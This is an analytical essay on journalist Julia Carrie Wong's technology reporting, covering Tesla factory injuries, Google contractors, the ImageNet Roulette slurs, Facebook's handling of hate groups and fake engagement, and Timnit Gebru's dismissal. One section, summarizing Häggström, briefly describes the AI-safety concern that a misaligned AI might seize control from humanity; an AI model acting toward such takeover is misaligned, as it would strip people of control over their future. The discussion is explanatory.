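# Julia Carrie Wong's technology reporting: labor, corporate accountability and AI ethics

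## Background: Wong's route to the technology beat, and the two camps in AI

Julia Carrie Wong is a journalist who covered technology companies for the Guardian from the mid-2010s until April 2021. Her sources were mostly people with little power over those companies, such as factory workers, contractors, whistleblowers and users whom a product had harmed. Her reporting on artificial intelligence covered damage that existing systems were doing, so it fits AI ethics, which studies such damage, more than AI safety, which studies how to keep very capable AI under human control. Her choice of stories does not show whether she has an opinion on AI safety.

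### From San Francisco politics to the Guardian

Wong studied at Harvard and then earned a master's degree in writing at the University of Iowa. She became a reporter in 2014, after quitting another job, and freelanced at first. Talking Biz News, a site that follows the careers of business journalists, lists Salon, In These Times, the New Yorker, USA Today and Vice among the outlets that ran her articles on Bay Area politics and the technology industry. She then joined the staff of SF Weekly, a local alternative paper, to cover news and politics.

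Talking Biz News dates Wong's move to the Guardian to 2015, while other biographical accounts give 2016. The paper was expanding its Silicon Valley team around then, and another technology reporter, Nellie Bowles, joined in January 2016, according to the Holmes Report's *In2Summit The Next Billion Dollar Fortune Will Come From VR*. Wong left the technology beat in 2021 but stayed at the newspaper. By July of that year she was a senior reporter covering the fight over critical race theory in American schools, according to Podknife's podcast listing *The Guardian’s Julia Carrie Wong* (2021).

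Wong covered labor before she covered technology. The author page at In These Times, a progressive magazine, lists ten of her articles, seven of them filed under "Labor". They deal with farmworkers in the California drought, a proposed bill of rights for San Francisco's retail workers, protests over Walmart, and the return of a popular boss at the supermarket chain Market Basket. Only two of the ten titles name a technology company, and Apple and Twitter were then just two of the many employers she wrote about.

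Her other early subject was the press. Between 17 March and 7 April 2014 she wrote six blog posts for The Nation, all in some way about journalism. They covered how few women and people of color worked in it, who wrote about policy, whether anyone would pay the women on Twitter whose posts news sites were collecting, and how freelance writers paid their rent.

### Technology companies as employers and neighbors

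In early 2014 more than 400 San Francisco city employees, many dressed as Cupid, marched on Twitter's headquarters to protest the company's tax break. Wong covered the march for Truthout in *San Francisco Protesters Take Aim at Twitter’s Tax Breaks*. The marchers belonged to Local 1021 of the Service Employees International Union (SEIU), which was bargaining with the city over contracts for more than 13,000 workers. Three years earlier Twitter had threatened to leave for the suburbs, and the city had responded by exempting companies in an area around Twitter's offices from payroll tax for six years. Wong cited a San Francisco Chronicle analysis that put the total cost of Twitter's exemption alone at $56 million, compared with the city's first estimate of $22 million.

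She reported that the union's argument was about what the money could have paid for. City workers had accepted furloughs, wage freezes and higher pension contributions during the recession, and the city now projected a deficit of $69 million. Larry Bradshaw, a paramedic and a vice president of the local, told her that the city could rebuild its safety net if technology companies paid their taxes, and that rising living costs were forcing members out of San Francisco. The story therefore presented Twitter both as a company that had received a tax break and as one that was driving up rents. Susan Gard, a spokesperson for the city's human resources department, doubted that the tax breaks would affect the negotiations and said the city was not asking for economic concessions. Twitter did not reply to requests for comment.

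Nobody in the article defends the tax break, although Wong did explain why the city had agreed to it and noted that it had attracted numerous companies. There was a case for it. KQED's *New Questions About Benefit of Tax Breaks for Mid-Market Tech Firms* put the breaks for 14 companies at $1.9 million in a single year, and found that those companies employed more than 2,700 people in a reviving part of the city. KQED's reporters were less sure that residents of the poor neighborhood nearby had gotten entry-level jobs as a result. One year's tax breaks and a six-year estimate measure different things, so the two sums do not contradict each other, but a reader who saw only one would get a very different idea of the bargain.

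The second company story was about security guards who worked for Apple but were not its employees. On 28 August 2014 (the date given in *In Support of Silicon Valley Security Officers, Workers, Community Leaders Arrested*, a 2014 page from the union campaign Stand for Security), twelve activists sat down in Apple's flagship San Francisco store. Police arrested them after they moved outside and blocked the entrance. They objected that Apple bought its security from Security Industry Specialists (SIS), a contractor that, according to SEIU, had no union contracts anywhere in the country. In *Guards Need Job Security of Their Own, Say Apple Store Protesters*, Wong treated Apple as an indirect employer, responsible for conditions it did not set but could change by choosing a different contractor.

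She supported this with figures from Working Partnerships USA, an advocacy group. Systems software developers in Santa Clara County earned a median of $63.62 an hour, while subcontracted security officers earned $14.17. Most of the officers had no paid sick days. They were also disproportionately Black and Latino, while the companies' direct employees were overwhelmingly white or Asian. The same article gives the union's starting rate for guards elsewhere in the area as $14, almost the same as the officers' median wage, so the benefits a union contract added were mostly yearly raises, health insurance, vacation, paid sick leave and job protection.

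That October a video spread online of men, many in Dropbox T-shirts, trying to clear young Latino players off a soccer field in the Mission District. In *Paying to Play in the Mission District* (2015), Naomi Adiv describes the clash as one between two ways of rationing a scarce field. The neighborhood's rule was that the winning team stayed on, but the newcomers had paid the parks department $27 for an hour. Many early accounts wrongly said they had booked through a smartphone app, when they had got the permit at a city office. Adiv thinks the error spread because it fitted what people already believed about technology workers. She also acknowledges that the pick-up system shut out weaker players and perhaps women and children. Two weeks after the video surfaced, the New Yorker published Wong's "Dropbox, Airbnb, and the Fight Over San Francisco's Public Spaces". The title suggests that Wong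 saw the dispute as part of a wider one over what technology companies and their customers could do with a city they shared with other people.

Wong's own explanation of the city's troubles was broader than these stories might suggest. In *What the Media Gets Wrong About San Francisco’s Gentrification Battles*, a March 2014 essay in The Nation, she objected to the phrase "culture war" and concluded, of residents fighting to stay in their homes, "That isn't culture. That's capitalism." She pointed out that the technology sector employed only 6 percent of the city's workers, fewer than tourism, healthcare or construction. She blamed the housing shortage partly on surrounding towns that would not build densely, and the city's thin budget partly on Proposition 13, a state measure that had restricted local tax revenue for decades.

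A month earlier she had been a guest on Belabored, Dissent magazine's labor podcast. The producers' episode description, which survives at LanguaTalk's *Belabored Podcast #43*, describes technology giants as unleashing "a wave of gentrification" and compares Google and Twitter to robber barons. Wong's essay gives several causes, while the description gives one. The difference matters because McElroy (2017), in *Mediating the Tech Boom*, found that the press was growing more polarized over the boom, with some journalists settling for simple accounts of technology as good or bad.

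### AI ethics and AI safety

None of this was about AI. To place her later work, readers need some idea of how people who study AI's effects on society are divided, which is not obvious from outside. Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing expert who went to work on safety at OpenAI in 2022, admitted that only months earlier he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" were near-synonyms. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, by the mathematician Olle Häggström (2024), starts from that admission.

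People in both fields want AI to turn out well for society, he writes, and differ mostly in emphasis. AI ethics deals with risks from existing technology. His examples are biased systems and their effect on social justice, misinformation through deepfakes, intellectual property, privacy, and AI's energy use. AI safety deals mainly with what happens once AI becomes capable enough to rival humanity for control. The central fear is that an AI whose goals conflict with human values will take over, possibly killing everyone. Researchers call a danger on this scale an existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future.

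Häggström's list does not include labor, but it is only illustrative. Exploitation of workers by companies that build or run AI is also a harm that exists now, so it belongs on the ethics side. However, not every story about a technology company's workforce is about AI ethics; the labor dispute involving Apple's security guards, for example, would have been the same at a bank.

Many writers have called the two fields "near-term" and "long-term". Häggström wants to drop these labels because the forecasts behind them have changed. As late as 2020 and 2021, forecasters usually thought AI powerful enough to threaten human control was decades away. The most ambitious of these forecasts, by Ajeya Cotra in 2020, spread its probability over a wide range of dates, with the median about thirty years away. By 2024, many estimates had dropped to fewer than ten years. Häggström thinks it invites confusion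 to call something "long-term" when leading experts think it may happen this decade.

Another reason to prefer his definitions is that they sort problems by the kind of harm. A classifier that mislabels people because of their race and an AI that escapes its operators' control would be different problems even if both appeared in the same year. The two fields still overlap in places, and Häggström points to research on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, as an example.

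He says openly that he has taught AI ethics and sat on committees about it, but that his sympathies and his research are mostly with AI safety. This hardly affects the definitions, but it matters more for his account of the quarrel between the camps over public attention. His references also include a 2023 Atlantic article, "AI doomerism is a decoy", by M. Wong, a different journalist, so the article is not evidence of Julia Carrie Wong's views.

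### Inferring a reporter's stance

News reporters seldom state their views on the subjects they cover, so readers have to infer them from what a reporter emphasizes. A reporter's choice of stories is the most accessible evidence, but also the easiest to read too much into, because editors assign and refuse stories. Wong's seven labor articles in In These Times reflect the magazine's interests as well as her own. The pattern would mean more if it continued at a general newspaper, where she could have covered product launches or venture capital.

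A reporter's choice of interviewees is better evidence, because it shapes what the story can contain. The Objective's *Tech journalism must center the workers that keep Big Tech running* gives the example of Uber, which has an app but whose workers are mostly drivers. A journalist who talks to its drivers rather than its engineers will probably write about pay instead of software. The article also cites the reporter Sam Harnett, who argues that journalists repeated the industry's flattering descriptions of itself and sometimes invented their own.

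Wong applied this test to other news outlets. In her gentrification essay, she noted that a PBS NewsHour segment of almost eight minutes showed the Mission's Latino residents in the background but interviewed only white San Franciscans. She also found that two of the fifteen articles in a New York magazine package touched on the severe economic stress of the city's poor and working class.

By the same test, her own articles tilt clearly toward union sources. Four of the five named people who speak in the Twitter story are union officers. In the Apple story, the named speakers are a union organizer and Kayla Gordon, a former SIS guard who had become a union activist. The guards on duty would not give interviews. One said he was not allowed to, and the organizer told Wong that workers were frightened. That would explain why she relied on the union to find people who could talk. Her reliance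 on the union also means that these stories largely present the views of workers who had already joined a campaign, though readers could take them for the views of workers in general.

How much space a company gets for its reply is harder to judge, since the company partly decides it. Accountability reporting, which compares what an institution says with what it does, depends on asking for an answer, and Wong asked Apple for one. She reported that an Apple spokesperson came to the store during the sit-in and refused to answer questions, and that the company then ignored her written ones. She also reported the organizer's allegation that the contractor, SIS, intimidated and retaliated against union supporters, and she herself called SIS "arguably one of the most egregious offenders". She printed no answer from SIS to the allegation and did not say whether she had sought one.

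Interviews and signed opinion pieces can show what a reporter believes, as the line about capitalism does, but only on the subject they discuss, so a view about housing in 2014 does not show what the reporter thinks about machine intelligence.

The following account of Wong's years at the Guardian relies on her interviews, company statements, official records and independent descriptions of her articles. These sources don't allow a count of her stories or an analysis of their wording, and they tend to favor stories that other people found worth discussing. The absence of a topic from them is weak evidence of anything. It is even weaker for existential risk, because during most of her time on the beat, even people who worried about it generally expected the danger to be decades away, which gave a news reporter little to report.

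## 2017 to 2019: Tesla's factory workers and a biased image classifier

On 18 May 2017 the Guardian published Wong's story about injuries at Tesla's car factory in Fremont, California. Current and former employees told her about intense production pressure, a lot of overtime and workers getting hurt, according to The Pump Handle, a public health blog. They also said that managers pressed them to work through pain and belittled safety complaints, according to BloombergQuint's *Tesla Probed by California Regulator on Workplace Conditions* (2018).

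Jonathan Galescu, a production technician, told Wong he had seen people pass out and "hit the floor like a pancake", and said "they just send us to work around him". Michael Sanchez was on disability leave with two herniated discs in his neck, which he blamed on years of working on cars that hung above him. Tesla disagreed about the cause. The Truth About Cars' *Tesla Releases Statement on Worker Safety Days Before Scathing Report* mentions both men and reports that many of the workers Wong interviewed shared Tesla chief executive Elon Musk's enthusiasm for electric cars.

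Apple had ignored Wong's questions in 2014, but Musk gave her a phone interview. He said it was "incredibly hurtful" and, he thought, false to claim that he didn't care, and that he had put his desk in the most painful part of the factory. He also argued that because Tesla was losing money, nobody could accuse it of skimping on safety to raise its profits. That argument addresses Tesla's motive, but a company that is struggling to survive may push its workers harder than a comfortable one.

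Tesla replied to the story before it came out. Several journalists had called the company at about the same time with similar allegations, and in a blog post of 14 May it blamed "a concerted and professional media push" by the United Auto Workers (UAW), the union then trying to organize the plant. Tesla warned that the journalists' articles would rely on "a small number of complaints and anecdotes" and ignore its safety data for 2017. Teslarati's *Tesla emphasizes factory safety, preempts possible smear campaign by auto union* reprints the post in full.

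The union was campaigning on safety, and a campaign can influence which workers a reporter meets. Anecdotes are also limited evidence, because the factory had more than 10,000 workers and a reporter could find a dozen injured people in any car plant of that size. Finding out whether Fremont was unusual requires comparing injury rates.

### What the injury logs show

American regulators use the total recordable incident rate, the number of injuries and illnesses a year per 100 full-time workers. The formula is:

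rate = recordable cases × 200,000 ÷ total hours worked

The 200,000 is the number of hours 100 people work in a year at 40 hours a week for 50 weeks. A case is recordable if work contributed to it and it led to days off, restricted duties or medical treatment beyond first aid. Because the formula divides by hours, someone who works 60 hours a week counts as one and a half workers. Overtime therefore raises the rate only if the extra hours are more dangerous than the normal ones.

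Workers who asked for the Tesla plant's 2016 injury log received two versions of it. The version dated 1 February 2017 listed 705 injuries and the one dated 3 May listed 840, according to EHS Today's *Tesla* (2017). Worksafe, a worker advocacy group in Oakland, calculated a rate of 8.1 injuries per 100 full-time workers for the year. With 840 injuries, that implies about 20.7 million hours, or 10,370 full-time workers. Over the same hours, 705 injuries would give a rate of 6.8, close to the latest industry average available that spring, 6.7.

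Tesla later said that temp agencies had not told it about those 135 injuries. If the first count had also left out the temps' hours, the uncorrected rate would have been somewhat higher than 6.8.

Worksafe published its analysis six days after Wong's story. It also calculated a rate for serious injuries, meaning those that led to days away from work, restricted duty or a job transfer. In 2015 that rate was 7.9 at Fremont and 3.9 across the industry. The December update, Worksafe's *Analysis of Tesla Injury Rates* (2017), gives three full years:

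| Year | All recordable injuries: Tesla | Industry | Serious injuries: Tesla | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 8.4 | 7.3 | 7.1 | 4.2 |
| 2015 | 8.8 | 6.7 | 7.9 | 3.9 |
| 2016 | 8.1 | 6.2 | 7.3 | 4.0 |

Worksafe was not neutral. In *Talking Tesla*, its director, Doug Parker, argued that the workers needed "a genuine – and collective – voice at work", and UAW's *Report by Worksafe* publicized the findings. Galescu, one of Wong's sources, was the employee who obtained the logs. However, the counts were Tesla's own, and the company did not dispute that its rate had been above average from 2013 to 2016, according to Business Insider's *A new report slams Tesla working conditions*. Worksafe was apparently wrong that Tesla had submitted the February log to Cal/OSHA, California's workplace safety regulator. Cal/OSHA told EHS Today that it had no record of this.

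Tesla's better argument was that the plant had changed. It had added a third shift, which it said cut the average week to about 42 hours, and it reported an injury rate of 4.6 for the first quarter of 2017. Musk told shareholders in June that many injuries used to happen when people worked ten or eleven hours a day. The workers had told Wong something similar, but Musk described it as a past problem.

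Worksafe objected that a few months of data might be incomplete, and the full-year figures supported its caution. Tesla recorded 722 injuries in 2017, a rate of about 6.2, and its new safety chief, Laurie Shelby, described the earlier claims as a "snapshot in time", according to Reveal, a nonprofit investigative newsroom. Industrial Equipment News reported that Shelby put the improvement over 2016 at nearly 25 percent. By Tesla's own count, the factory had become safer but was about average, although the company had said in May that it was much better than average.

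That count was also in some doubt. In April 2018 Reveal compared the official logs with Tesla's internal tracking system and found injuries that the company had left out of the logs because it classified them as personal medical problems. Tesla defended its decision in each of the dozen cases Reveal raised, saying medical professionals had found no connection to work. It also called Reveal "an extremist organization" working with union supporters. Reveal had interviewed more than three dozen current and former employees and managers, and many of them, including safety professionals, had no part in the union drive.

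Cal/OSHA issued its findings in December 2019. Eidelson and Hull (2020), in *Tesla sent incomplete worker safety injury reports, California regulator says*, report that the annual summaries Tesla sent to the government left out 44 percent of the incidents in its own logs for 2016 and 4 percent for 2018. Adding the 36 missing cases for 2018 raises that year's injury rate from 6.2 to 6.5, compared with 6.1 for the industry. The agency also fined Tesla $400 for failing to record 14 other injuries properly in its logs, and Tesla appealed.

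Worksafe based its table on the logs, not the summaries, so the missing 44 percent is less of a problem for the table than it sounds. Fourteen cases over about five years also do not come close to proving the systematic undercounting that former safety staff described to Reveal. But Musk had told investors in 2018 that Cal/OSHA had investigated and found no underreporting, while the agency said it had not set out to verify the overall accuracy of Tesla's records.

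So Tesla was wrong to suggest that the injured workers in Wong's story gave a misleading picture of the plant, at least for the years up to 2016. But an injury rate can't confirm individual accounts, such as what damaged Sanchez's neck or whether supervisors sent people to work around an unconscious man. Reveal found an internal entry about a worker who overheated, fainted and hit his or her head on the floor, but nothing connects it to the incident Galescu described.

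The testimony is still the only evidence for the claims about managers. The logs are a poor check on those claims because they leave out anyone who works through pain without reporting it. If managers did discourage complaints, the recorded rate would be too low.

### Google Assistant's contractors

In 2019 Wong took the same approach to the people who build AI, reporting on Pygmalion, the team of linguists behind Google Assistant. Boing Boing's summary of her story, *The army of contractor-linguists who power Google Assistant* (2019), explains that the team wrote out the many ways a person might ask for, say, a five-minute timer, along with grammars that let the software respond. One Google employee told Wong that "artificial intelligence is not that artificial." Fox News, also summarizing the story, put the team at 40 to 50 Google employees and about 200 temporary workers hired through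 agencies.

The contractors alleged that they had worked unpaid overtime in the hope of getting permanent jobs. One former linguist said the rule was never to log more than 40 hours, although nobody told them not to work more. This is harder to check than an injury rate because the timesheets, the obvious record, allegedly left hours out. When Google and the agency Adecco asked contractors to submit their unpaid hours, one of Wong's sources had not kept track of them and could claim nothing.

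Google employees supported her story, telling her anonymously that they had a tacit incentive to get unpaid work out of the contractors. Google replied that its policy required payment for all overtime and that it would compensate anyone who had not been paid for it. It was already investigating a report of a possible violation that it had received in February.

In 2021 the New York Times and the Guardian reported that Google might have underpaid temps in at least 16 countries by about $100 million over nine years, according to Gizmodo. Dice's *Google Underpaid Temp Workers for Many Years* (2021) reports that Google's compliance chief conceded the company had not handled the process to its own standards. The dispute was about whether temps' pay rates matched those of comparable employees. It makes careless treatment of temps more believable, but it is not evidence of unpaid overtime.

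### ImageNet Roulette

In September 2019, Wong wrote about her own experience with ImageNet Roulette, a web app by the researcher Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen that labeled any face in an uploaded photo. Other technology reporters had been having fun with it, but when Wong, who is biracial, uploaded her picture, she got two slurs for East Asian people. She wrote that it was strange to have technology "affirm my identity with a racist and dehumanising slur", as Silicon Republic reported. Her article appeared on 18 September, according to a citation by the scholar Olga Goriunova.

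The slurs came from ImageNet, a collection of 14 million labeled pictures that researchers use to train image-recognition software. Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Fairer Datasets*, who include some of ImageNet's creators, describe how it was made. With the app added at the end, the route was as follows:

1. In 1985 psychologists and linguists at Princeton began to build WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms, each with a short definition. Some of the sets contain slurs.
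2. In 2009 the ImageNet team took its categories from WordNet. It removed any whose definition included a warning such as "offensive" or "derogatory", but slurs without a warning got through.
3. For each category, the team's software collected pictures from search engines. These relied mostly on captions and tags, and only about a tenth of the results were right.
4. Over 50,000 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, checked 160 million candidate pictures. Each worker saw a category, its definition and a set of images, and clicked on the images that matched. Pictures on which enough workers agreed went into ImageNet.
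5. Crawford and Paglen trained a classifier on the "person" categories alone. When someone uploaded a photo, a face detector found the face and the classifier chose a label from those it had learned.

The slurs entered at step 1, and the team's filter missed them at step 2. Ruiz (2019), in *Leading online database to remove 600,000 images*, pointed to the prejudices of the low-paid workers at step 4, but those workers did not choose the words. They did contribute a subtler bias, because people agree most easily on stereotypical pictures. Under "Bahamian", for instance, ImageNet had mostly pictures of people in traditional costumes that Bahamians wear only on special occasions.

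Other users got results like Wong's. BuzzFeed News' *Here's How That Weird Face App Everyone Is Using Works* found that the app labeled many people of color only by ethnicity, sometimes with racist terms, while the white reporter and his white editor got labels unrelated to race. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023) treats users' posts of their results as an informal audit. Such audits are useful for discovering a problem but not for measuring it, since people are more likely to post a shocking label than a dull one.

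Crawford and Paglen write in *Excavating AI* that the app's offensive labels were there "by design", to show what happens when developers train a system on bad data. Most software that used ImageNet was never trained on those labels, because developers usually relied on a smaller version with 1,000 categories, only three of which were kinds of people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. The app did insult Wong, but it was an art project, so her experience shouldn't be read as a test of commercial face recognition.

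On 17 September, the day Wong posted her result on Twitter, the ImageNet team announced that it would remove 600,040 images. Twelve graduate students had reviewed the 2,832 person categories and marked 1,593 as unsafe, which covered slurs as well as labels that could offend in the wrong context, such as those for sexual orientation or religion. Yang and colleagues judged that only 158 of the other 1,239 categories described something visible in a photo, which ruled out labels such as "philanthropist".

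The dates contradict some accounts, including *Participation and Division of Labor*, that credit the app with this decision. The team began its project in September 2018, blocked downloads of the full collection in January 2019, and submitted its paper in August. Neither the app's publicity nor Wong's article can have started the work, though the publicity may have affected when the team made its announcement.

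Paglen was not entirely happy about the removal. He told Barber (2019), in *The Viral App That Labels You Isn't Quite What You Think*, that copies of the data were probably still on servers and home computers, so removing the public version only made its biases harder to reproduce and study. One graduate student working on bias in ImageNet had asked the team for the data that year and received no reply. Crawford and Paglen add that earlier systems had already been trained on such collections, and that outsiders need the originals to trace the source of a system's errors.

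This is a serious objection, but it only supports keeping the images available to researchers, not leaving strangers' photos on the open web under insulting labels. Crawford and Paglen themselves accept that taking such collections down deals with the most obvious privacy violations. The team published the identification numbers of the unsafe categories, so researchers can still see which ones it removed, and it said it would discuss restoring researchers' access to the data.

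Lyons (2020), in *Excavating "Excavating AI"*, accuses Crawford and Paglen of contradicting themselves on informed consent for the use of facial images in their essay and exhibitions. Lyons had a stake in the argument because he had helped create one of the collections they criticized, but his involvement does not affect the question of consent.

The app went offline on 27 September 2019. ImageNet (2021) reported that the team had removed 2,702 person categories by March 2021, which leaves about 130. The smaller version of ImageNet kept all of its 1,000 categories. Alexander Wong, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, had told Barber that about 15 percent of ImageNet's "nonperson" pictures also have people in them, so a model might learn, for example, to associate Black people with basketball. He thought such biases were more likely to have reached widely used software than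 anything in the person categories.

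## 2019 to 2021: Facebook, Google and Timnit Gebru

### White nationalist groups on Facebook

In March 2019, after the mosque attacks in Christchurch, New Zealand, Facebook announced that it would ban content promoting white nationalism and white separatism. AlterNet's *White nationalist groups are still on Facebook despite ban* (2019) lists the organizations Wong found still posting there that November, including Red Ice TV, VDare, American Free Press, the Affirmative Right and two Holocaust denial groups.

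In 2018 a Facebook spokesperson had told Wong that it made no difference whether hate groups posted hateful messages or family pictures, because "as organized hate groups, they have no place on our platform". The Counter Extremism Project's *The Far Right on Facebook* quotes the statement. Under that rule, Wong only had to show that the groups she found were hate groups, not that any particular post was hateful. She took her findings to Heidi Beirich of the Southern Poverty Law Center (SPLC), which tracks extremist groups and campaigns against them. Beirich told her that every group was white nationalist and that this was "not even up for debate".

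Some of the groups did present themselves as publishers. Joan Donovan, a Harvard researcher, told Wong that Red Ice TV presented itself as a news organization but was mainly a political one, and compared it to the Ku Klux Klan printing its own newspapers. Wong was asking whether Facebook followed the policy it had announced. Even readers who share Donovan's view of Red Ice might fairly object to the policy itself, because it lets a social network decide which publications count as news.

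Facebook first told Wong it was investigating. By 27 November it had banned Red Ice TV and the Affirmative Right for violating its rules on organized hate, but VDare's page was still up, according to Engadget's *Facebook bans two prominent white nationalist groups after Guardian report* (2019). Engadget concluded that Facebook increasingly seemed to act against such groups only when someone shamed it. The timing fits that explanation, though two bans don't establish a general rule. In a statement included in the Southern Poverty Law Center's *Facebook's Strategy for Taking Down Hate Groups is Spotty and Ineffective* (2020), Facebook said that most of the organized-hate content it removed came from routine review, and that it sometimes mapped out a group to remove a whole network at once.

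The Holocaust denial groups were a separate matter because Facebook did not ban Holocaust denial in 2019. The spokesperson told Wong that the company limited the reach of such posts and kept the groups out of its automated recommendations. Facebook later cracked down on denial, but in mid-November 2020 The Markup (2020) found pages for well-known denial groups still active. Facebook's algorithms were recommending related content to people who visited those pages, which is hard to reconcile with what the company had told Wong a year earlier. The Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* found that Facebook's software had even automatically generated a page for one white supremacist group. *Broken Promises* attributed the failures partly to the company's heavy reliance on AI and user reports to find prohibited material.

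After her story came out, Wong received dozens of hate emails, including a racist rape threat that arrived over Thanksgiving. Talking Biz News reported that she told a Guardian podcast the groups had attacked her on social media and scrutinized her racial background. She also said that when she alerted Facebook to the groups, "They did nothing," but the company banned two of them within the month.

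In *Online harassment of women reporters chillingly real*, Sullivan dates the start of the abuse against Wong to several years earlier, when Wong tweeted in support of a journalist whom a white nationalist site had targeted. Sullivan links the death and rape threats of 2019 to another story, about the man accused of a mass shooting in El Paso and his alleged post on the message board 8chan. Wong had panic attacks so severe that she took time off work. She said the Guardian helped with digital security and accepted that the trauma could count as a workplace injury.

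The threats and slurs included no criticism of Wong's reporting that she could answer, such as an argument that VDare did not meet Facebook's definition of organized hate. Sullivan worried that such abuse would lead journalists to avoid these subjects or leave the profession.

### Google and Timnit Gebru

On 2 December 2020, Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, announced on Twitter that the company had fired her. Wong covered the dispute, which was over a paper about large language models, a technology central to Google's business. Gebru was known for research showing that facial recognition often misidentified people of color, and she had co-founded Black in AI, a group supporting Black researchers.

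Gebru had written the paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, with the linguist Emily Bender and others. It asked whether language models were becoming too big. These models learn from enormous amounts of text which words are likely to follow others. Training a large one uses a lot of energy, and the paper pointed out that the people most exposed to climate change were among the least likely to benefit. Much of the text comes from the internet, where some groups write far more than others, so collecting more of it does not make it representative. A model can therefore absorb and repeat common prejudices. It can also produce fluent text without understanding it, and readers who assume there is a mind behind the words may be easier to mislead.

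The size of the collections makes these problems harder to find. Columbia Journalism Review's *Google silences and then fires a Black artificial-intelligence expert* (2020) quotes the paper's conclusion that "a methodology that relies on datasets too large to document is inherently risky." ImageNet's team at least had a list of categories to review, but a mass of text from the web has no such list.

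Gebru and Google agreed on much of what happened next but described it differently. She told MIT Technology Review that a vice-president, Megan Kacholia, ordered her in the week before Thanksgiving to retract the paper. Gebru spent the holiday writing a six-page response to the objections, as best she could understand them, and asked for a conversation. Kacholia replied asking her to confirm that she had retracted the paper or removed the authors' names. Gebru then set conditions for staying at Google. She also wrote to an internal mailing list for women and their allies, telling colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because "there is zero accountability".

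Google treated Gebru's conditions as a resignation and made it effective immediately, saying parts of her email to the list were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". Jeff Dean, the head of AI research, told staff that she had submitted the paper a day before its deadline, though the company expected two weeks' notice. He said that the reviewers had found it below Google's standard and that it "ignored too much relevant research".

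Gebru's departure from Google is better described as a dismissal than a resignation. She had raised the possibility of leaving by saying she would go unless certain things changed, but Google chose the date and gave her conduct as the reason for acting quickly.

The dispute over the paper is harder to settle. Gebru said it had 128 citations and that her team had sent it to many of the people it cited, deliberately including some who built language models and some who might disagree. The number of citations doesn't show whether they were the right ones, and she acknowledged that the team still had a document full of feedback to work through. The outstanding feedback was a reason to revise the paper, but it doesn't explain why Google wanted it withdrawn or why Gebru never learned who had reviewed it. She said Google had watered down her team's findings before, and she had expected something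 similar this time.

By 15 December more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 people elsewhere had signed a petition that called the dismissal "unprecedented research censorship" and "an act of retaliation". Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, had by then promised to look into the circumstances. He wrote to staff that the company had to accept responsibility for the fact that a prominent Black woman had "left Google unhappily", which matched the company's account that she had left rather than been dismissed. Gebru replied that he was sorry for how it had played out, not for what Google had done to her.

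On Twitter, Wong contrasted Google's treatment of Gebru with its treatment of Andy Rubin, a former executive. She wrote that the company gave Rubin $90 million and "a hero's farewell" despite credible allegations of sexual misconduct, while Gebru lost her job over "a somewhat critical email expressing frustration with problems Google has admitted it has". Rubin has denied misconduct.

Wong's comment was a rare open statement of opinion on a story she covered, and by describing Gebru as "unceremoniously fired" it took her side on the disputed question of whether she was fired. It was about how Google treats its people, much like Wong's earlier concern with its contractors, and did not mention language models. The comparison with Rubin's departure is only suggestive. Two departures under different circumstances can make a company look hypocritical, but Rubin's payout has no bearing on whether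 Gebru's paper was ready to publish. Speaking to MIT Technology Review, Gebru made nearly the same comparison without naming anyone.

Some commentators thought the press had accepted Gebru's story too easily. The hosts of the podcast episode *What In The Everloving Name Of Diversity, Equity, And Inclusion* (2020) and their guest Jon Stokes, a founder of the technology site Ars Technica, discussed claims by some Google employees that the truth was more complicated. Their links included posts from throwaway Reddit accounts, which are difficult to verify. The hosts also had to correct several of Stokes's statements. He had called Gebru a sociologist by training, but her doctorate came from Stanford's AI laboratory. His theory of how Google turned against her team was also wrong, because she had joined the company later than he thought.

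These errors weaken the episode as a source, but the case for Google does not depend on them. An employer may refuse an employee's conditions, review research that its staff publish under its name, and object when a manager tells colleagues to give up on an official program. Gebru's supporters have to accept this, though Google could have done all of it without cutting off her account before she could tell her own team. The episode's notes do not mention Wong, but the criticism applies to her tweet, which left out the conditions Gebru had set.

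### Sophie Zhang and fake engagement

Sophie Zhang joined Facebook as a data scientist in January 2018, on a team that dealt with fake engagement (likes, comments and shares from inauthentic accounts). Most of it was ordinary spam. In her spare time she looked for politicians who were using it, and about six months after starting she found that the president of Honduras, Juan Orlando Hernández, was one of them.

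Hernández's staff exploited a gap in Facebook's rules. A person could have only one account, under a real name, but could run any number of Pages, which Facebook meant for businesses and public figures. A Page could like, share and comment much as an account could. An operator could create hundreds of Pages, give each a human name, a photo and a job title, and use them all to praise the same politician. Popovich (2021), summarizing Wong's report in *Facebook Whistleblower Sophie Zhang Shares Her Story*, writes that one person ran hundreds of these Pages along with Hernández's official one. In August 2018, Hernández was receiving 90 percent of all known fake political engagement in Honduras.

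Zhang explained the harm of fake engagement to the British Parliament's Joint Committee on the Draft Online Safety Bill (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2021). She said that Romania's dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu had to bus in real people to fill a square, and that the crowd turned on him during his speech in 1989, whereas online a few people can pass for a crowd that will never turn on anyone. She also distinguished fake engagement from misinformation, which depends on what someone says. Ten thousand fake accounts posting that cats are adorable would break Facebook's rules, though the message is harmless. In her experience, most misinformation was spread by real people who believed it. News coverage of her disclosures often treated the two as the same thing.

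Zhang reported the Honduras network to one team after another. A manager told her, "I don't think Honduras is big on people's minds here." Facebook took nine months to open an investigation and eleven and a half to act. In July 2019 it removed 181 accounts and 1,488 Pages in Honduras. Gleicher (2019) explained in *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior in Thailand, Russia, Ukraine and Honduras* that the company was acting on behavior, not content. Zhang told the committee that the network came back immediately.

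In Azerbaijan, supporters of the ruling party used the same loophole to attack opposition figures and independent media in comments posted by their Pages, according to Panorama.am's *Facebook removes a troll farm connected to Azerbaijan's ruling party* (2020). Facebook removed 7,665 of these Pages in October 2020, about a year after Zhang had warned the company. They made up 96 percent of that month's worldwide total of 7,947 in Facebook's *October 2020 CIB Report* (2020). Global Voices' *How Azerbaijan's government abused Facebook's loopholes* (2021) cites a local monitoring group's reports that the problem continued after the removal.

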